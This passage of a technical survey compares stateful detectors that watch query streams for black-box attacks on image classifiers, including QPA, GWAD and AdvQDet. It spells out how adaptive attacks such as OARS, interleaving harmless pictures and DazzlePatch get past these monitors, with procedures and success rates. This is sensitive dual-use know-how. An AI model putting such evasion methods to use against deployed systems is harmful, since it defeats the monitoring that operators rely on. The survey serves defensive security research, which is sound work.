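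Wider spacing accounts for most of the rest. With σ fixed at 0.01 and no search, NES succeeded on 93% of those CIFAR-10 images and 64% of the ImageNet images. Adding resampling and a spacing suited to the detector raised these rates to 99% and 100%. The tests used different query limits and numbers of images, so these figures show only roughly how much each change adds.

Resampling alone should do little for an attack whose queries are very close together. Blacklight flags at least 98% of the queries from unmodified NES. At a 98% refusal rate, an attacker who gets five draws for each probe has about a 10% chance of getting even one answer. Filling a set of 50 probes would take about 2,500 draws. At a 10% refusal rate, the same set takes about 56 draws, and five refusals in a row happen only once in 100,000 cases. Resampling helps far more once the spacing is about right, or when an attack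 such as Square already spaces its queries widely.

The search helps most when the attacker can't easily guess a good spacing. Feng and colleagues made Blacklight stricter, so that about 15 shared hashes were enough for a match instead of more than 25. The best of three fixed spacings then worked on 28% of CIFAR-10 images. Running the adaptive version of NES on the remaining images raised the total to 89%. On ImageNet, the total rose from 60% to 90%.

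Disguises that ignore refusals generally do much worse than OARS. *Query Provenance Analysis* compares OARS with random rotations of up to 10 degrees and random shifts and zooms of up to 10%. The random disguises succeeded about 8% of the time on average against either detector, while OARS succeeded 78% of the time against Blacklight and 88% against PIHA. The one large exception was the Boundary Attack on CelebA-HQ, which succeeded 96% of the time against Blacklight with random disguises, more often than with OARS.

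In one NES attack with OARS on ImageNet, Blacklight let through 97.4% of the 3,075 queries made before the attack succeeded. It refused about 80 queries, which is less than half the number used in a single search.

### Attempts to repair the detectors

Feng and colleagues tried other window sizes and quantisation steps for Blacklight, but OARS still evaded it. The window calculation suggests that such changes don't raise the σ an attacker needs by enough. Either doubling the quantisation step to 100 or halving the window to 10 values would raise the σ needed on CIFAR-10 from about 0.009 to about 0.017. NES works almost as well at 0.05, and the OARS search on CIFAR-10 doesn't try anything smaller. To force the attacker above 0.05, the operator would have to make the ratio of step to window about six times larger. Ordinary images would then start to match each other, since Blacklight already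 flags noticeably more of them at a step of 100.

Replacing Blacklight's hashes with standard perceptual hashes didn't help either. Feng and colleagues tested three on CIFAR-10:

- aHash records which parts of a shrunken image are brighter than average.
- pHash uses the strengths of the image's slow wave patterns.
- A wavelet hash uses patterns that each cover only part of the image.

The adaptive version of NES succeeded on 94% to 95% of images against these hashes, and the adaptive Boundary Attack on about 84%. Any threshold low enough to avoid flagging ordinary users also missed widely spaced attack queries. The final version of the paper also covers PDQ, a perceptual hash from Facebook, which did not solve this problem either.

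A trained encoder did better, but only on larger images. Feng and colleagues trained encoders with SimCLR, the method that AdvQDet later adapted, and hashed their output vectors to keep lookups fast. The table compares this extractor with Blacklight's hashes, both at the stricter threshold. It shows the share of correctly labelled images on which the ordinary or the adaptive attack succeeded.

| Feature extractor | NES, CIFAR-10 | NES, ImageNet | Boundary, CIFAR-10 | Boundary, ImageNet |
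|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight's hashes | 89% | 90% | 100% | 62% |
| Trained encoder | 88% | 43% | 86% | 29% |

On ImageNet, the encoder roughly halved the success rate of both attacks, which is consistent with AdvQDet's later success against OARS. It still failed on CIFAR-10, so training an encoder to recognise edited copies isn't enough. AdvQDet's broader starting model and adversarial training probably also contributed to its success.

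Running Blacklight and PIHA together seems more promising, because they respond to different kinds of change and a query has to evade both. Feng and colleagues tested this combination on CIFAR-10.

| Attack with OARS | Blacklight alone | PIHA alone | Both | Average queries against both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99% | 83% | 81% | 1,627 |
| Square | 93% | 99% | 95% | 205 |
| HopSkipJump | 82% | 76% | 67% | 3,159 |
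| QEBA | 98% | 95% | 91% | 2,078 |
| SurFree | 81% | 67% | 63% | 137 |
| Boundary | 98% | 90% | 89% | 2,821 |

Using Blacklight and PIHA together was only slightly better than using PIHA alone, lowering the attacks' average success rate from 85% to 81%. The attacker doesn't need to know which detector refused a query, because the search continues until it finds a spacing that both accept, which is the wider of the two that they require individually. Only HopSkipJump needed many more queries, about twice as many as in the 1,000-image test against Blacklight alone.

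All of these repairs still base the decision on a query's nearest neighbour, so an attacker can still infer from a refusal that one pair of queries was too close. Later detectors, including the one in *Query Provenance Analysis*, look for patterns across many queries, even when each query is far enough from the others to pass.

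## Detectors that judge the whole sequence of queries

Suppose an attacker uses OARS to keep every query to at most 20 hashes in common with any earlier one, below the 26 that Blacklight needs for a match. One such query might come from someone who photographed the same scene twice, but five hundred in a row almost certainly come from an attack, because unrelated photographs share hardly any hashes. Three detectors published since OARS look for this kind of accumulated evidence. They need more queries before they can decide, so a very short attack may finish first.

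### Query Provenance Analysis: linking each query to its closest predecessor

Li and colleagues (a different team from Blacklight's) start from the shape of a typical attack. The attacker sends a cluster of probes around one point, moves to a new point and sends another cluster there. If each query is linked to the earlier query it most resembles, the attack grows into a large branching tree, while ordinary queries mostly stay on their own. Query Provenance Analysis (QPA) builds and judges these trees in five steps:

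1. It computes a set of hash values for the new query, using PIHA's feature extractor. The similarity of two queries is the share of hash values they have in common.
2. It finds the most similar earlier query. If the similarity is above a threshold T, it links the two and gives the link a weight equal to the similarity.
3. It adds up the weights in each connected group of queries. The total is the group's anomaly score.
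4. It applies a statistical test to find groups whose scores are unusually high.
5. A neural network examines the shape of each suspicious group with more than 15 queries and decides whether it is an attack. If so, the operator rejects the query.

The store starts with about 1,000 ordinary images, each in its own group, and T is the 90th percentile of the similarities among them. QPA therefore still has a pairwise threshold, but it is much lower than Blacklight's or PIHA's, and crossing it once has no consequence. To stay out of the tree altogether, an attacker would have to send queries about as dissimilar as unrelated photographs.

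Adding up the weights works better against OARS than averaging them. Each query adds at most one link, so a group of n queries has n − 1 links, and its score is

$$\mathrm{score} = (n-1)\,\bar{w}$$

where w̄ is the average similarity. OARS lowers w̄ but can't avoid raising n. If 500 attack queries have an average similarity of only 0.3, the group scores about 150. Two nearly identical holiday photographs with a similarity of 0.95 score 0.95.

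### From a high score to a verdict

The statistical test is Grubbs's test, which checks whether the largest value in a sample is an outlier. It computes

$$G = \frac{Y_{\max}-\bar{Y}}{s}$$

where Y_max is the largest score, Ȳ is the mean and s is the standard deviation. The score is an outlier if G exceeds a critical value, which is 2.88 for a sample of 20 at the 1% significance level that QPA uses. (The paper prints this inequality the wrong way round.) QPA repeats the test until it finds no more outliers.

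Grubbs's test is prone to masking, in which several large values raise the mean and standard deviation so much that none of them stands out. If one group in 20 has a high score and the rest are near zero, G is 4.25, but if three groups have equally high scores, G is only 2.32 and the test detects no outlier. This would be a serious problem if the test used only the 20 highest-scoring groups, which QPA keeps in memory, but it probably uses more. When Li and colleagues ran four attacks at once, using the first 200 queries of each, QPA caught 94% of the queries if the attacks had different target images and 97% if they shared one. With 1,000 groups in the sample, an attacker would need more than 50 groups with equally high scores for masking to hide them.

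The last step needs a neural network because a group can score highly without being an attack. When Li and colleagues removed the network, average precision (the share of flagged queries that belonged to an attack) fell from 98% to 37%. The network is a graph convolutional network, in which each node repeatedly combines its own numbers with those of its neighbours. QPA's trees have numbers only on their links, so QPA first converts each tree to a line graph, where every link becomes a node and two nodes are joined if the original links shared a query.

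The line graph distinguishes an attack's cluster of probes from a chain of loosely related pictures. For example, four equally strong links can join five queries in a star or a chain. Both line graphs have four nodes, but the star's has six connections because all four links share the central query, while the chain's has three because only neighbouring links share a query. The line graphs therefore differ, but the anomaly score is the same for both.

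Li and colleagues trained a separate network for each dataset, using five sequences from each of the attack algorithms they later tested. Their results therefore don't show how well a network would recognise an attack that builds a different kind of tree. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same graph to detect attempts to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions.

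### QPA's results

Li and colleagues tested six attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CelebA-HQ. To imitate a real service, they mixed unmodified attacks with ordinary images so that attack queries made up only 1% of the traffic. QPA flagged 96% of the attack queries on average, compared with 71% for Blacklight and 77% for PIHA. It took about 20 queries to make its first detection, while the other two took about 5.

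Most of QPA's advantage came from two attacks. On ImageNet, it flagged 99% of the queries from both the Boundary Attack and SurFree, while Blacklight flagged 3% and 5%. For HopSkipJump on CIFAR-10, QPA flagged fewer queries (89%) than Blacklight (95%) or PIHA (97%).

On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues found that Blacklight flagged 7% of SurFree's queries, but *Mind the Gap* (Park, McLaughlin and Alouani, 2025) reports 98.8%, close to the figure in the Blacklight paper. The length of the attack probably explains much of the difference. In the QPA tests, SurFree needed only 167 queries on average to succeed, whereas Park and colleagues kept each attack running until it had used up its query budget. The extra queries come late in the search, when the steps are small and the queries are easiest to match.

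OARS attacks had an average success rate of 4.08% against QPA, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA. On ImageNet, every OARS attack failed against QPA. Random rotations, shifts and zooms succeeded 0.29% of the time against QPA, compared with about 8% against the older detectors.

On ImageNet, the NES attack with OARS that evaded Blacklight also evaded PIHA, after 2,839 queries. Against QPA, it stopped after 614 queries because it found no direction in which to continue. No two queries were similar enough to cross the usual threshold for a match, but the anomaly score of the group of queries kept rising. In a similar test, 84% of ordinary queries had no link to any earlier query.

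The attacks that succeeded were mostly short. The highest success rates were 20% for Square and 18% for QEBA, both on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues explain that these attacks can fool the classifier on some images within ten queries, and QPA cannot classify a group of so few queries. The ℓ∞ version of Square needs a median of 11 queries on an undefended ImageNet model, so more than half of its successful attacks would finish before QPA had enough queries to classify them. Li and colleagues instead tested the ℓ2 version, which took 346 queries on average.

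### GWAD: the angle between one change and the next

Park and colleagues don't measure how similar the queries are. Their detector, Gradient Watch Adversarial Detection (GWAD), looks at how each query differs from the one before it, and compares the directions of successive changes. For queries x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, the change is δᵢ = xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁. The feature, called delta similarity, is the cosine of the angle between two successive changes:

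$$DS_i = \frac{\delta_{i-1}\cdot\delta_i}{\lVert\delta_{i-1}\rVert\,\lVert\delta_i\rVert}$$

It is 1 when the second change is in the same direction as the first, 0 when the two are at right angles, and −1 when they are in opposite directions.

Suppose an image has only two pixel values and an NES attacker is estimating the gradient at (10, 10). The attacker uses two noise patterns, (1, 0) and (0, 1). For each pattern, the attacker sends one query with the pattern added to (10, 10) and then one with the pattern subtracted from it.

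| Query | Pixel values | Change from the last query | Delta similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (11, 10) | – | – |
| 2 | (9, 10) | (−2, 0) | – |
| 3 | (10, 11) | (1, 1) | −0.707 |
| 4 | (10, 9) | (0, −2) | −0.707 |

For query 3, the calculation is (−2 × 1 + 0 × 1) / (2 × √2) = −0.707, an angle of 135 degrees. The two noise patterns in this example are at right angles. Real noise patterns are random, but two random patterns with thousands of values are also almost exactly at right angles, so NES keeps producing values close to −0.707.

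If the attacker makes the noise ten times larger, the queries become (20, 10), (0, 10), (10, 20) and (10, 0). The changes are ten times longer, but the angles and the delta similarities stay the same. So wider spacing, the main tool of OARS, doesn't hide an attack from GWAD.

HopSkipJump produces a different value because it doesn't send its probes in mirrored pairs. The supplement to *Mind the Gap* (2025) shows that three successive probes with independent noise patterns of equal length give a delta similarity of −0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 120 degrees. This value is the most common because about 96% of the attack's queries estimate gradients.

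### Telling an attack from ordinary pictures

Unrelated photographs also have an average delta similarity of about −0.5, for much the same reason as HopSkipJump's probes. Park and colleagues measured a mean of −0.494 for CIFAR-10 images. Since the average can't distinguish HopSkipJump's probes from ordinary images, GWAD has to use the spread. The standard deviation was 0.39 for ordinary CIFAR-10 images, but the geometry of random noise implies only about 0.01 for HopSkipJump's probes. Delta similarity varies much more for photographs because their large areas of similar colour make their pixel values far from independent.

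GWAD sorts the last 256 delta similarities into a histogram with 200 equal bins from −1 to 1, plus one for values of exactly 1. After rescaling, the 201 counts go into a small neural network that labels the traffic as ordinary or as one of six attacks. Each delta similarity needs three queries, so the first full histogram requires 258 queries. A shorter history may be enough to detect an attack. In a test on HopSkipJump and Sign-Flip, another hard-label attack, the network detected at least 99.4% of the attack traffic using histograms from only 16 queries. The longer history mainly helped it identify which attack was used.

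Park and colleagues made the attack examples by running each of the six attacks on ten images. For ordinary traffic, they drew random numbers from four normal distributions with roughly the mean and spread of real images, instead of using real images. The detector is therefore easy to train for a new service, but it will work poorly if the service's real traffic has a different distribution.

### GWAD's results and its dependence on order

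After training on attacks against a CIFAR-10 classifier, the network detected at least 99.4% of the traffic from each of the six attacks against other CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. It also detected all the traffic from QEBA and SurFree, which were not in its training data, although QEBA estimates gradients in nearly the same way as HopSkipJump. For the Boundary Attack on CIFAR-10, its detection rate was 99.98%, compared with 24% for Blacklight and 38% for PIHA.

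On CIFAR-10, the OARS versions of NES, HopSkipJump and QEBA never succeeded against GWAD, and the OARS version of Square succeeded 5% of the time. The same attacks succeeded 71% to 100% of the time against Blacklight and PIHA. Square was probably the exception because it doesn't estimate gradients, so it doesn't have to produce the angles that GWAD was built to find.

Park and colleagues also tried to disturb the angles directly by multiplying each noise pattern by a random factor of up to 3. This makes the probes unequal in length, which spreads out HopSkipJump's delta similarities, but GWAD still detected over 99% of the traffic. Independent noise of any length gives values between −1 and 0, whereas ordinary photographs often give positive ones. Shifting the average of the noise worked better. GWAD's detection was perfect for shifts of up to 24% of the image's brightness range and then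 began to fail. At a 30% shift, NES succeeded only 10% of the time, but HopSkipJump still succeeded 62%.

An easier way to evade GWAD is to send ordinary pictures between the attack queries. In the two-pixel example, suppose the attacker sends an unrelated picture, (30, 40), between queries 2 and 3. The changes become (−2, 0), (21, 30), (−20, −29) and (0, −2), and the delta similarities become −0.57, −1.00 and 0.82, so the −0.707 that indicated an attack no longer appears.

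GWAD tolerated up to 1.5 ordinary pictures per attack query and still detected about 80% of the traffic when there were 2 per attack query. When Park and colleagues sent 100 ordinary pictures for every 10 attack queries, it detected at most 0.12%. The extra pictures increase the number of queries the attacker must send but don't otherwise hinder the attack. With 2.5 ordinary pictures per attack query, Sign-OPT, a hard-label attack, needed 7,095 queries on average instead of 2,221.

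The same problem arises even if the attacker does nothing to cause it, because a busy service receives queries from many users at once. At the 1% attack rate of the QPA tests, there would be about 99 other queries for each attack query. The operator would have to either remove the unrelated queries first or run GWAD separately for each account, which brings back the problem of Sybil accounts.

Park and colleagues chose the second option and added a filter called the Screener. It shrinks each query to 32 × 32 pixels, keeps only the outlines of objects and stores the result as 1,024 bits. It then compares the query with the previous 100 and passes it to GWAD only if its outlines resemble those of one of them. With this filter, detection at the ten-to-one ratio rose to between 99.2% and 99.95%.

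The Screener is a pairwise similarity detector with a fixed threshold, so it may be open to the attacks that GWAD was meant to withstand. Park and colleagues report no test of OARS against the combined system. The Screener's short memory is another possible weakness. In the ten-to-one test, the attack queries arrived in batches, so most of them had a recent neighbour to match. If an attacker sent more than 100 unrelated pictures after every query, the Screener would have no earlier attack query to match. Park and colleagues also tried memories of up to 1,000 queries, which worked about as well.

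### Correlation in the model's answers

QPA and GWAD use only the queries. The detector by Lee and colleagues also uses the classifier's probabilities for them, which the operator can see even if users receive only labels. Each step of an attack builds on earlier answers, so the probability of the original label tends to drift. A fixed camera may also send hundreds of similar pictures, but Lee and colleagues expect the probabilities for those pictures to vary without a pattern over time.

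The detector's first phase finds similar queries with a modified version of Blacklight's hashing. It rounds pixel values to levels 80 steps wide instead of 50, so the rounding removes larger changes. It also moves a few values up to the next level at random, on average less than one per window. This extra randomness is meant to stop attackers from working out which changes will break a match. For a CIFAR-10 image, the detector then picks 45 windows and flags the query if more than 33 of them also appear in earlier queries. For an ImageNet image, it picks 75 windows and flags the query if more than 7 match.

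Flagged queries that resemble each other form a subsequence. Once a subsequence has at least 15 queries, the second phase takes the label that the classifier gave to the first one and lists the probability of that label for every query in order. It applies the Ljung–Box test, a standard check for correlation between values at different points in a series:

$$Q = n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{h}\frac{\hat{\rho}_k^{\,2}}{n-k}$$

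Here n is the number of queries, and ρ̂ₖ is the correlation between each value and the one k places earlier. The detector declares an attack if independent values would have a probability below 0.025 of giving a Q at least this large. For example, with 15 queries and only neighbouring values compared (h = 1), a correlation of 0.6 gives Q = 6.56 and a probability of about 0.01, so the detector would declare an attack. A correlation of 0.3 gives Q = 1.64 and a probability of 0.20, which is above the threshold.

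Lee and colleagues tested Boundary, HopSkipJump, HopSkipJump with frequency mixing, Square and the score-based attack SimBA on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each attack they used 20 target images and inserted the first 50 queries into a shuffled stream of 5,000 ordinary images and 2,000 camera stills. The detector identified all the attack queries on CIFAR-10 and 98% to 100% on ImageNet. Blacklight, with its default settings, identified an average of 97% on CIFAR-10 and 91% on ImageNet.

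These figures measure how well the detector can identify an attack afterwards more than whether it can stop one. On average, it took up to 20 queries to identify an attack on CIFAR-10 and up to 45 on ImageNet. If it identifies an attack at the 45th of 50 queries, a count of 50 detected queries includes those the classifier has already answered. Fast attacks such as DPAttack often finish within 50 queries against an undefended classifier.

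The second phase also has a gap, because it was designed to ignore random noise added to a single image. Lee and colleagues made 100 sequences, each by adding random noise to a single image 50 times, treated them as harmless, and reported that the detector let all of them through on both datasets. But HopSkipJump estimates a gradient by sending noisy copies of one image. Each copy is chosen without using the answers to the others, so their probabilities needn't be correlated until the attacker moves to a new point. An attacker might therefore get at least one complete gradient estimate without triggering the detector.

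### The test against OARS covers only the first phase

Lee and colleagues ran the OARS versions of HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack against the first phase alone, and neither succeeded within 50,000 queries. For the Boundary Attack on CIFAR-10, OARS set the standard deviation of the noise to 8.1 brightness steps, about twice its setting against Blacklight. The wider rounding levels evidently forced the queries further apart.

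That result doesn't show that the complete detector resists OARS. The first phase alone refuses every query that looks too similar, but the complete detector refuses only those that also belong to a correlated subsequence of at least 15 queries, so the attacker gets more answers. The test also used only 20 images per dataset, and an attack with a true success rate of 10% would have a 12% chance of failing on all of them. On CIFAR-10, both attacks also failed against Blacklight, so the comparison with Blacklight is uninformative.

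### How the tests differ

The three papers used such different conditions that their success rates can't rank the detectors.

| | QPA | GWAD | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance measure | ℓ2, except ℓ∞ for NES | ℓ2 | each attack's published settings |
| Goal of the attacks | targeted for NES, HopSkipJump and QEBA | untargeted | not specified |
| Ordinary queries mixed in | yes, 99% of traffic, in the detection tests | only in the tests of interleaving | yes, except in the OARS tests |
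| OARS attacks | six, on 100 images per dataset | four, on CIFAR-10 | two, on the first phase only |
| Other adaptive attacks | random rotations, shifts and zooms | interleaving, changes to the noise | frequency mixing |

The distance measure matters most for Square. The OARS figures for Blacklight and PIHA probably come from Feng and colleagues, who used the ℓ∞ version of Square. Li and colleagues list Square as an ℓ2 attack in their own tests. If both descriptions are right, the 84% against Blacklight and the 0% against QPA on ImageNet are for two different attacks. It is less clear which version Park and colleagues used against GWAD, because they describe all their attacks as ℓ2 but ran OARS with Feng and colleagues' code, which uses ℓ∞ for NES and Square. Ali and colleagues later ran the ordinary ℓ∞ version of Square against both QPA and GWAD, and it succeeded far more often than these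 results suggest.

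## How the newer detectors fared under independent attack

AdvQDet, QPA and GWAD all did well against OARS in their developers' own tests. In June 2026, Ali and colleagues published an independent evaluation of the three in the Findings track of CVPR, a computer vision conference. They say the developers of all three claimed a 0% success rate for OARS, but only AdvQDet's did. Their main concern was that a detector might withstand OARS and still fail against attacks its developers hadn't tried.

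QPA and AdvQDet each protected an ImageNet classifier, and the attacks used 200 images, each from a different class. GWAD protected a CIFAR-10 classifier, which Ali and colleagues attacked with 1,000 images. The classifiers labelled all these images correctly before the attacks. The attacker could see the classifier's scores, and any wrong label counted as success.

### OARS fails, but many squares succeed

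In tests by Ali and colleagues, the OARS version of Square mostly failed against the two stronger detectors. It had no success against AdvQDet after five runs of 700 queries per image. Against QPA, it succeeded on 4% of images in the first run and 7% after five. The researchers didn't repeat the test with the other OARS attacks.

The ordinary Square attack did much better against QPA. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, it succeeded on 32.5% of images after one run and 41.5% after five, although QPA flagged 98% of its queries. That left about 13 of 700 queries answered. QPA doesn't evaluate a group until it has more than 15 queries, so the attack probably succeeded before QPA could detect it.

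When the attack repainted 150 squares at each step instead of one, its success rate in the first run rose to 59.5% and the share of flagged queries fell to 17%. This is odd because the OARS version of Square also searches for a number of squares that avoids detection, yet it failed. Its trial queries may form a group that QPA detects, causing QPA to reject later queries that link to that group. An attacker who starts with 150 squares would leave no such group. OARS may therefore have failed because of how it searches, so its failure is weak evidence that QPA can withstand widely spaced queries.

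Ali and colleagues also ran an ℓ2 version of Square against QPA. The attack succeeded only 1% of the time, and they attribute the difference to the distance measure. But the ℓ2 budgets were 0.5 and 1.0, while changing all 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture by 0.05 gives an ℓ2 distance of 19.4. If the budgets are plain ℓ2 distances, the attacker could change the picture far less, and the small budget alone could explain the low success rate.

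### DazzlePatch

AdvQDet was harder to evade, because it recognises slightly altered copies of a picture almost every time. Ali and colleagues designed a new attack, DazzlePatch, that hides the target image inside other pictures. It works as follows:

1. The attacker cuts a large patch from the centre of the target image and alters it with Square, staying within the perturbation budget.
2. The attacker pastes the patch over the centre of an unrelated photograph, called the host, so that only the host's border remains visible. Each query uses a new host.
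3. The attacker sends the combined picture and reads the scores. If the detector flags the query, the attacker ignores the answer. Otherwise, the attacker keeps the alteration if it makes a mistake more likely.
4. Once the classifier gives a wrong label, the attacker continues, trying to raise its confidence in that label.
5. After the last query, the attacker puts the altered patch back into the original image.

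The finished example has the original image's border, and its centre differs from the original by at most ε, so it meets the ℓ∞ budget. The intermediate queries are far from the original image, but the budget doesn't apply to them.

The hosts have to be real pictures. When Ali and colleagues used random noise as the border, AdvQDet flagged 99.6% of queries and the attack succeeded on 5% of images. AdvQDet flagged 97% of queries when the border was a small CIFAR-10 picture enlarged to full size, compared with 45% for ordinary photographs. The encoder seems to ignore a border with little recognisable content and compare the centres.

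For the main tests, Ali and colleagues took the hosts from 993 photographs of snowmobiles and snowploughs. They chose these because the similar backgrounds should help the detector. A real attacker could use more varied photographs.

### Why the patch size matters

A larger patch makes the queries more alike, so the detector flags more of them. But restoring the original border then changes less of the picture, so the wrong label is more likely to remain. Ali and colleagues used patches 160 and 170 pixels wide in pictures 224 pixels wide, covering 51% and 58% of the area.

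Even this small difference in patch size had a large effect on detection. In two successive runs with the same budget and nearly the same images, AdvQDet flagged 44% of queries with the smaller patch and 66% with the larger one.

The attacker optimises the patch inside pictures that are left out of the final result. If a snowy border contributed to the mistake, the classifier may return to the correct label when the border is removed. Raising the classifier's confidence in the wrong label makes this less likely. In one run against AdvQDet, the attack succeeded on 21% of images with this step and 13.5% without it.

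Against AdvQDet, the attacker also tests each version of the patch in three different hosts and adds up the results. This technique, known as expectation over transformation, favours alterations that work whatever the border looks like. Each version takes three queries, so 700 queries cover only about 233 versions.

### Results by budget and number of runs

Ali and colleagues repeated each attack with new random choices, starting with an empty query store each time. They re-attacked only the images on which the attack had not yet succeeded, and raised the budget when repeats added few new successes. The table gives the total share of images on which each attack had succeeded by a given stage, and the budget in use at that stage.

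| Detector | Runs | Budget (ℓ∞) | DazzlePatch | Square with 150 or 170 squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QPA | 1 | 0.05 | 34.5% | 59.5% |
| QPA | 5 | 0.05 | 54.5% | 67.5% |
| QPA | 10 | 0.07 | 77% | 88% |
| QPA | 15 | 0.09 | 87.5% | 96% |
| AdvQDet | 1 | 0.05 | 21% | 14% |
| AdvQDet | 5 | 0.05 | 34.5% | 23% |
| AdvQDet | 10 | 0.05 | 39% | 24.5% |
| AdvQDet | 16 | 0.07 | 54% | 31% |
| AdvQDet | 22 | 0.09 | 75.5% | 49% |

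Some of the intermediate percentages in the paper are wrong. For example, it gives 104 successes out of 200 as 48%. The counts add up and agree with the DazzlePatch figures in the table.

Square with 150 squares was more successful against QPA than DazzlePatch at every stage, but DazzlePatch was stealthier. In the first run, QPA flagged under 3% of DazzlePatch's queries, compared with 17% of Square's, a difference that would matter if the operator banned accounts.

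DazzlePatch did better than Square against AdvQDet. AdvQDet flagged 99.7% of Square's queries, so the attacker received only about two answers per run, too few to optimise anything. Square's successes must have come from images that the classifier gets wrong with almost any strong pattern of squares added. Ali and colleagues make a similar point about Square with a single square, which succeeded on 4.5% of images, always on the first query. They blame the classifier for these successes, not the detector.

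Square with 170 squares is therefore a useful baseline for blind guessing. In the first run, DazzlePatch succeeded on 42 images and Square on 28, a gap small enough to be due to chance. After ten runs the totals were 78 and 49, which is much stronger evidence that DazzlePatch evades the detector. But an attacker could have had more than half as many successes as DazzlePatch by guessing.

The larger budgets account for much of the highest figures. Budgets of 0.05, 0.07 and 0.09 allow changes of about 13, 18 and 23 brightness steps. By the tenth run against AdvQDet, DazzlePatch was succeeding on only one or two more images per run. It added 14 in the next run, when the budget rose to 0.07, and 20 in the first run at 0.09. Of the 151 images on which it eventually succeeded, 78 needed only 0.05, the budget in AdvQDet's original tests. For QPA, 109 of 175 did. Ali and colleagues note that the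 objects remain easy to recognise at 0.09, but the fairest comparison with the original results is at 0.05.

### What the restarts assume

Researchers often test classifiers by repeating an attack with new random choices, because one unlucky start can make a weak defence look strong. When they restart an attack on a stateful detector, they also assume that the operator has cleared the query store. Otherwise, the new queries might match those from the previous run.

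This is a reasonable assumption for QPA, whose developers, Li and colleagues, clear its store every 24 hours. An attacker could complete 15 runs in about two weeks. Wang and colleagues set no such schedule for AdvQDet. If the operator cleared AdvQDet's store monthly, 22 runs would take nearly two years.

An attacker who needs one particular image to fool the classifier may have to wait for those restarts. One who can use any of several images can move on to the next after a failure, so the first run matters most, and a 21% success rate means about one success in every five images. This attacker would need many new hosts, because the store would still contain the old ones, but photographs are easy to find.

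Several other conditions favoured the attacker. DazzlePatch needs scores, both to compare versions of the patch and to raise confidence in the wrong label. Ali and colleagues suggest that a hard-label attack could replace Square, but they didn't test this or targeted attacks, which are harder.

The attacker must also know which queries the detector has flagged. QPA refuses flagged queries, so the attacker can easily tell. Wang and colleagues recommend that AdvQDet instead return the stored answer to the earlier query. The attacker could detect this if the answer includes scores, because they would exactly match the earlier ones. If the answer is only a label, the attacker might mistake it for a new answer and keep a useless alteration.

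With a sample of 200 images, a success rate of 21% also has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way. That doesn't change the main conclusion about QPA, which let through far more attacks than its original tests suggested. The evidence against AdvQDet is weaker. DazzlePatch shows that the claimed 0% success rate doesn't hold in general, but AdvQDet still stopped most attacks at the original budget.

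### GWAD and the ordinary Square attack

An existing attack, Square, was enough to defeat GWAD. Ali and colleagues ran it with one square per step and up to 8,000 queries. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, the attack succeeded on more than 99% of images, and GWAD flagged only 0.7% of the queries. With a budget of 0.01, or about 2.5 brightness steps, the attack still succeeded on 63.8% of images, and GWAD flagged 8.7% of the queries.

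In GWAD's original tests, Park and colleagues instead required the ℓ2 norm of the change to be at most a tenth of the image's ℓ2 norm. Only 14.9% of images had adversarial examples that met this limit when the ℓ∞ budget was 0.05, which might suggest that GWAD does much better under ℓ2.

The attack on GWAD was not designed to meet the ℓ2 limit that GWAD's developers used. Changing every value by 0.05 reaches that limit in an image where every value is 0.5, and the same change exceeds it in a darker image. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, nearly every successful example also met the ℓ2 limit, for a success rate of 63.7%. An attacker bound by the ℓ2 limit would use this smaller budget, so GWAD also fails by its developers' measure.

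GWAD failed partly because the six attacks used to train it didn't include Square, which doesn't necessarily produce the angles that GWAD uses to detect attacks. The OARS version of Square had rarely succeeded in the original tests, but it changes several squares at once, and Ali and colleagues found that GWAD detects such changes better than changes to a single square.

GWAD's long history may also have helped the attacker, because the attack began only once all 256 entries were full. If those entries came from ordinary pictures, a quick attack would have finished before its own queries changed the histogram much. When Ali and colleagues shortened the history to 16 entries, GWAD flagged 36% of queries at the larger budget and 42% at the smaller one, but the attack's success rates hardly changed, at 99.5% and 59%. The tests don't appear to have included the Screener, GWAD's filter for unrelated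 pictures.

### Random cropping as a repair

DazzlePatch hides its queries by changing the border, so Ali and colleagues tried removing part of the border with random resized cropping, which keeps a random part of each query and enlarges it to full size. The patch from the target then makes up more of the image, which makes the queries easier to match.

Cropping is also a defence by itself, one of several that randomise a classifier's input. An attack such as Square keeps an alteration when the scores improve. If the defender crops every query differently, the scores vary even when the picture stays the same, so the attacker can't be sure which alterations helped.

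Adding cropping to AdvQDet lowered DazzlePatch's success rate from 21% to 11% in the first run, from 39% to 21.5% after ten runs, and from 75.5% to 49% after all 22. The paper's headline claim that cropping reduces success "by up to 26.5%" refers to the last drop, of 26.5 percentage points, which is about a third of the rate without cropping.

The attacker can recover much of this by making more queries. Ali and colleagues raised the limit to 5,000 queries and the number of hosts to match, tested each version of the patch in 20 hosts instead of three, and reduced the patch to 130 pixels, about a third of the picture. The success rate in a single run rose from 11% to 17%, and AdvQDet flagged only 17% of the queries. Cropping didn't stop the attack, but it meant the attacker needed about seven times as many queries. Ali and colleagues don't report how cropping affects the classifier's accuracy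 on ordinary pictures, which an operator would need to know before using cropping.

Other defences of this kind have also looked stronger before anyone designed an attack against them. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Luo and Guo, 2026) shows that adaptive attacks can bypass even the best earlier add-on defence that alters a model's output scores. That defence works differently from cropping, but the attacker's response was similar in that it adapted the attack to the added randomness.

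Comparing parts of images might be a more direct fix. Lee and colleagues anticipate an attacker who keeps the important region of an image and varies the background, and they define similarity as the distance between the two closest sub-images. On ImageNet, their detector needs so few matching windows that an unchanged patch covering half the image should easily provide enough.

DazzlePatch does change the patch, however, and altering many squares at once could break most of the matches. Using a new host in every query could also hide the correlation in the classifier's probabilities that the detector's second phase relies on. Lee and colleagues didn't test their detector against DazzlePatch.

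### A checklist for future tests

Ali and colleagues recommend five tests for any new stateful detector:

- Measure how often it flags ordinary queries.
- Test it under ℓ∞, even if it was designed with another distance measure in mind.
- Repeat each attack with new random choices, to find out whether the operator can afford to clear the store.
- Try several realistic perturbation budgets.
- Design an adaptive attack against that particular detector.

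None of the three detectors had gone through all five. For example, none of their developers had repeated attacks with new random choices.

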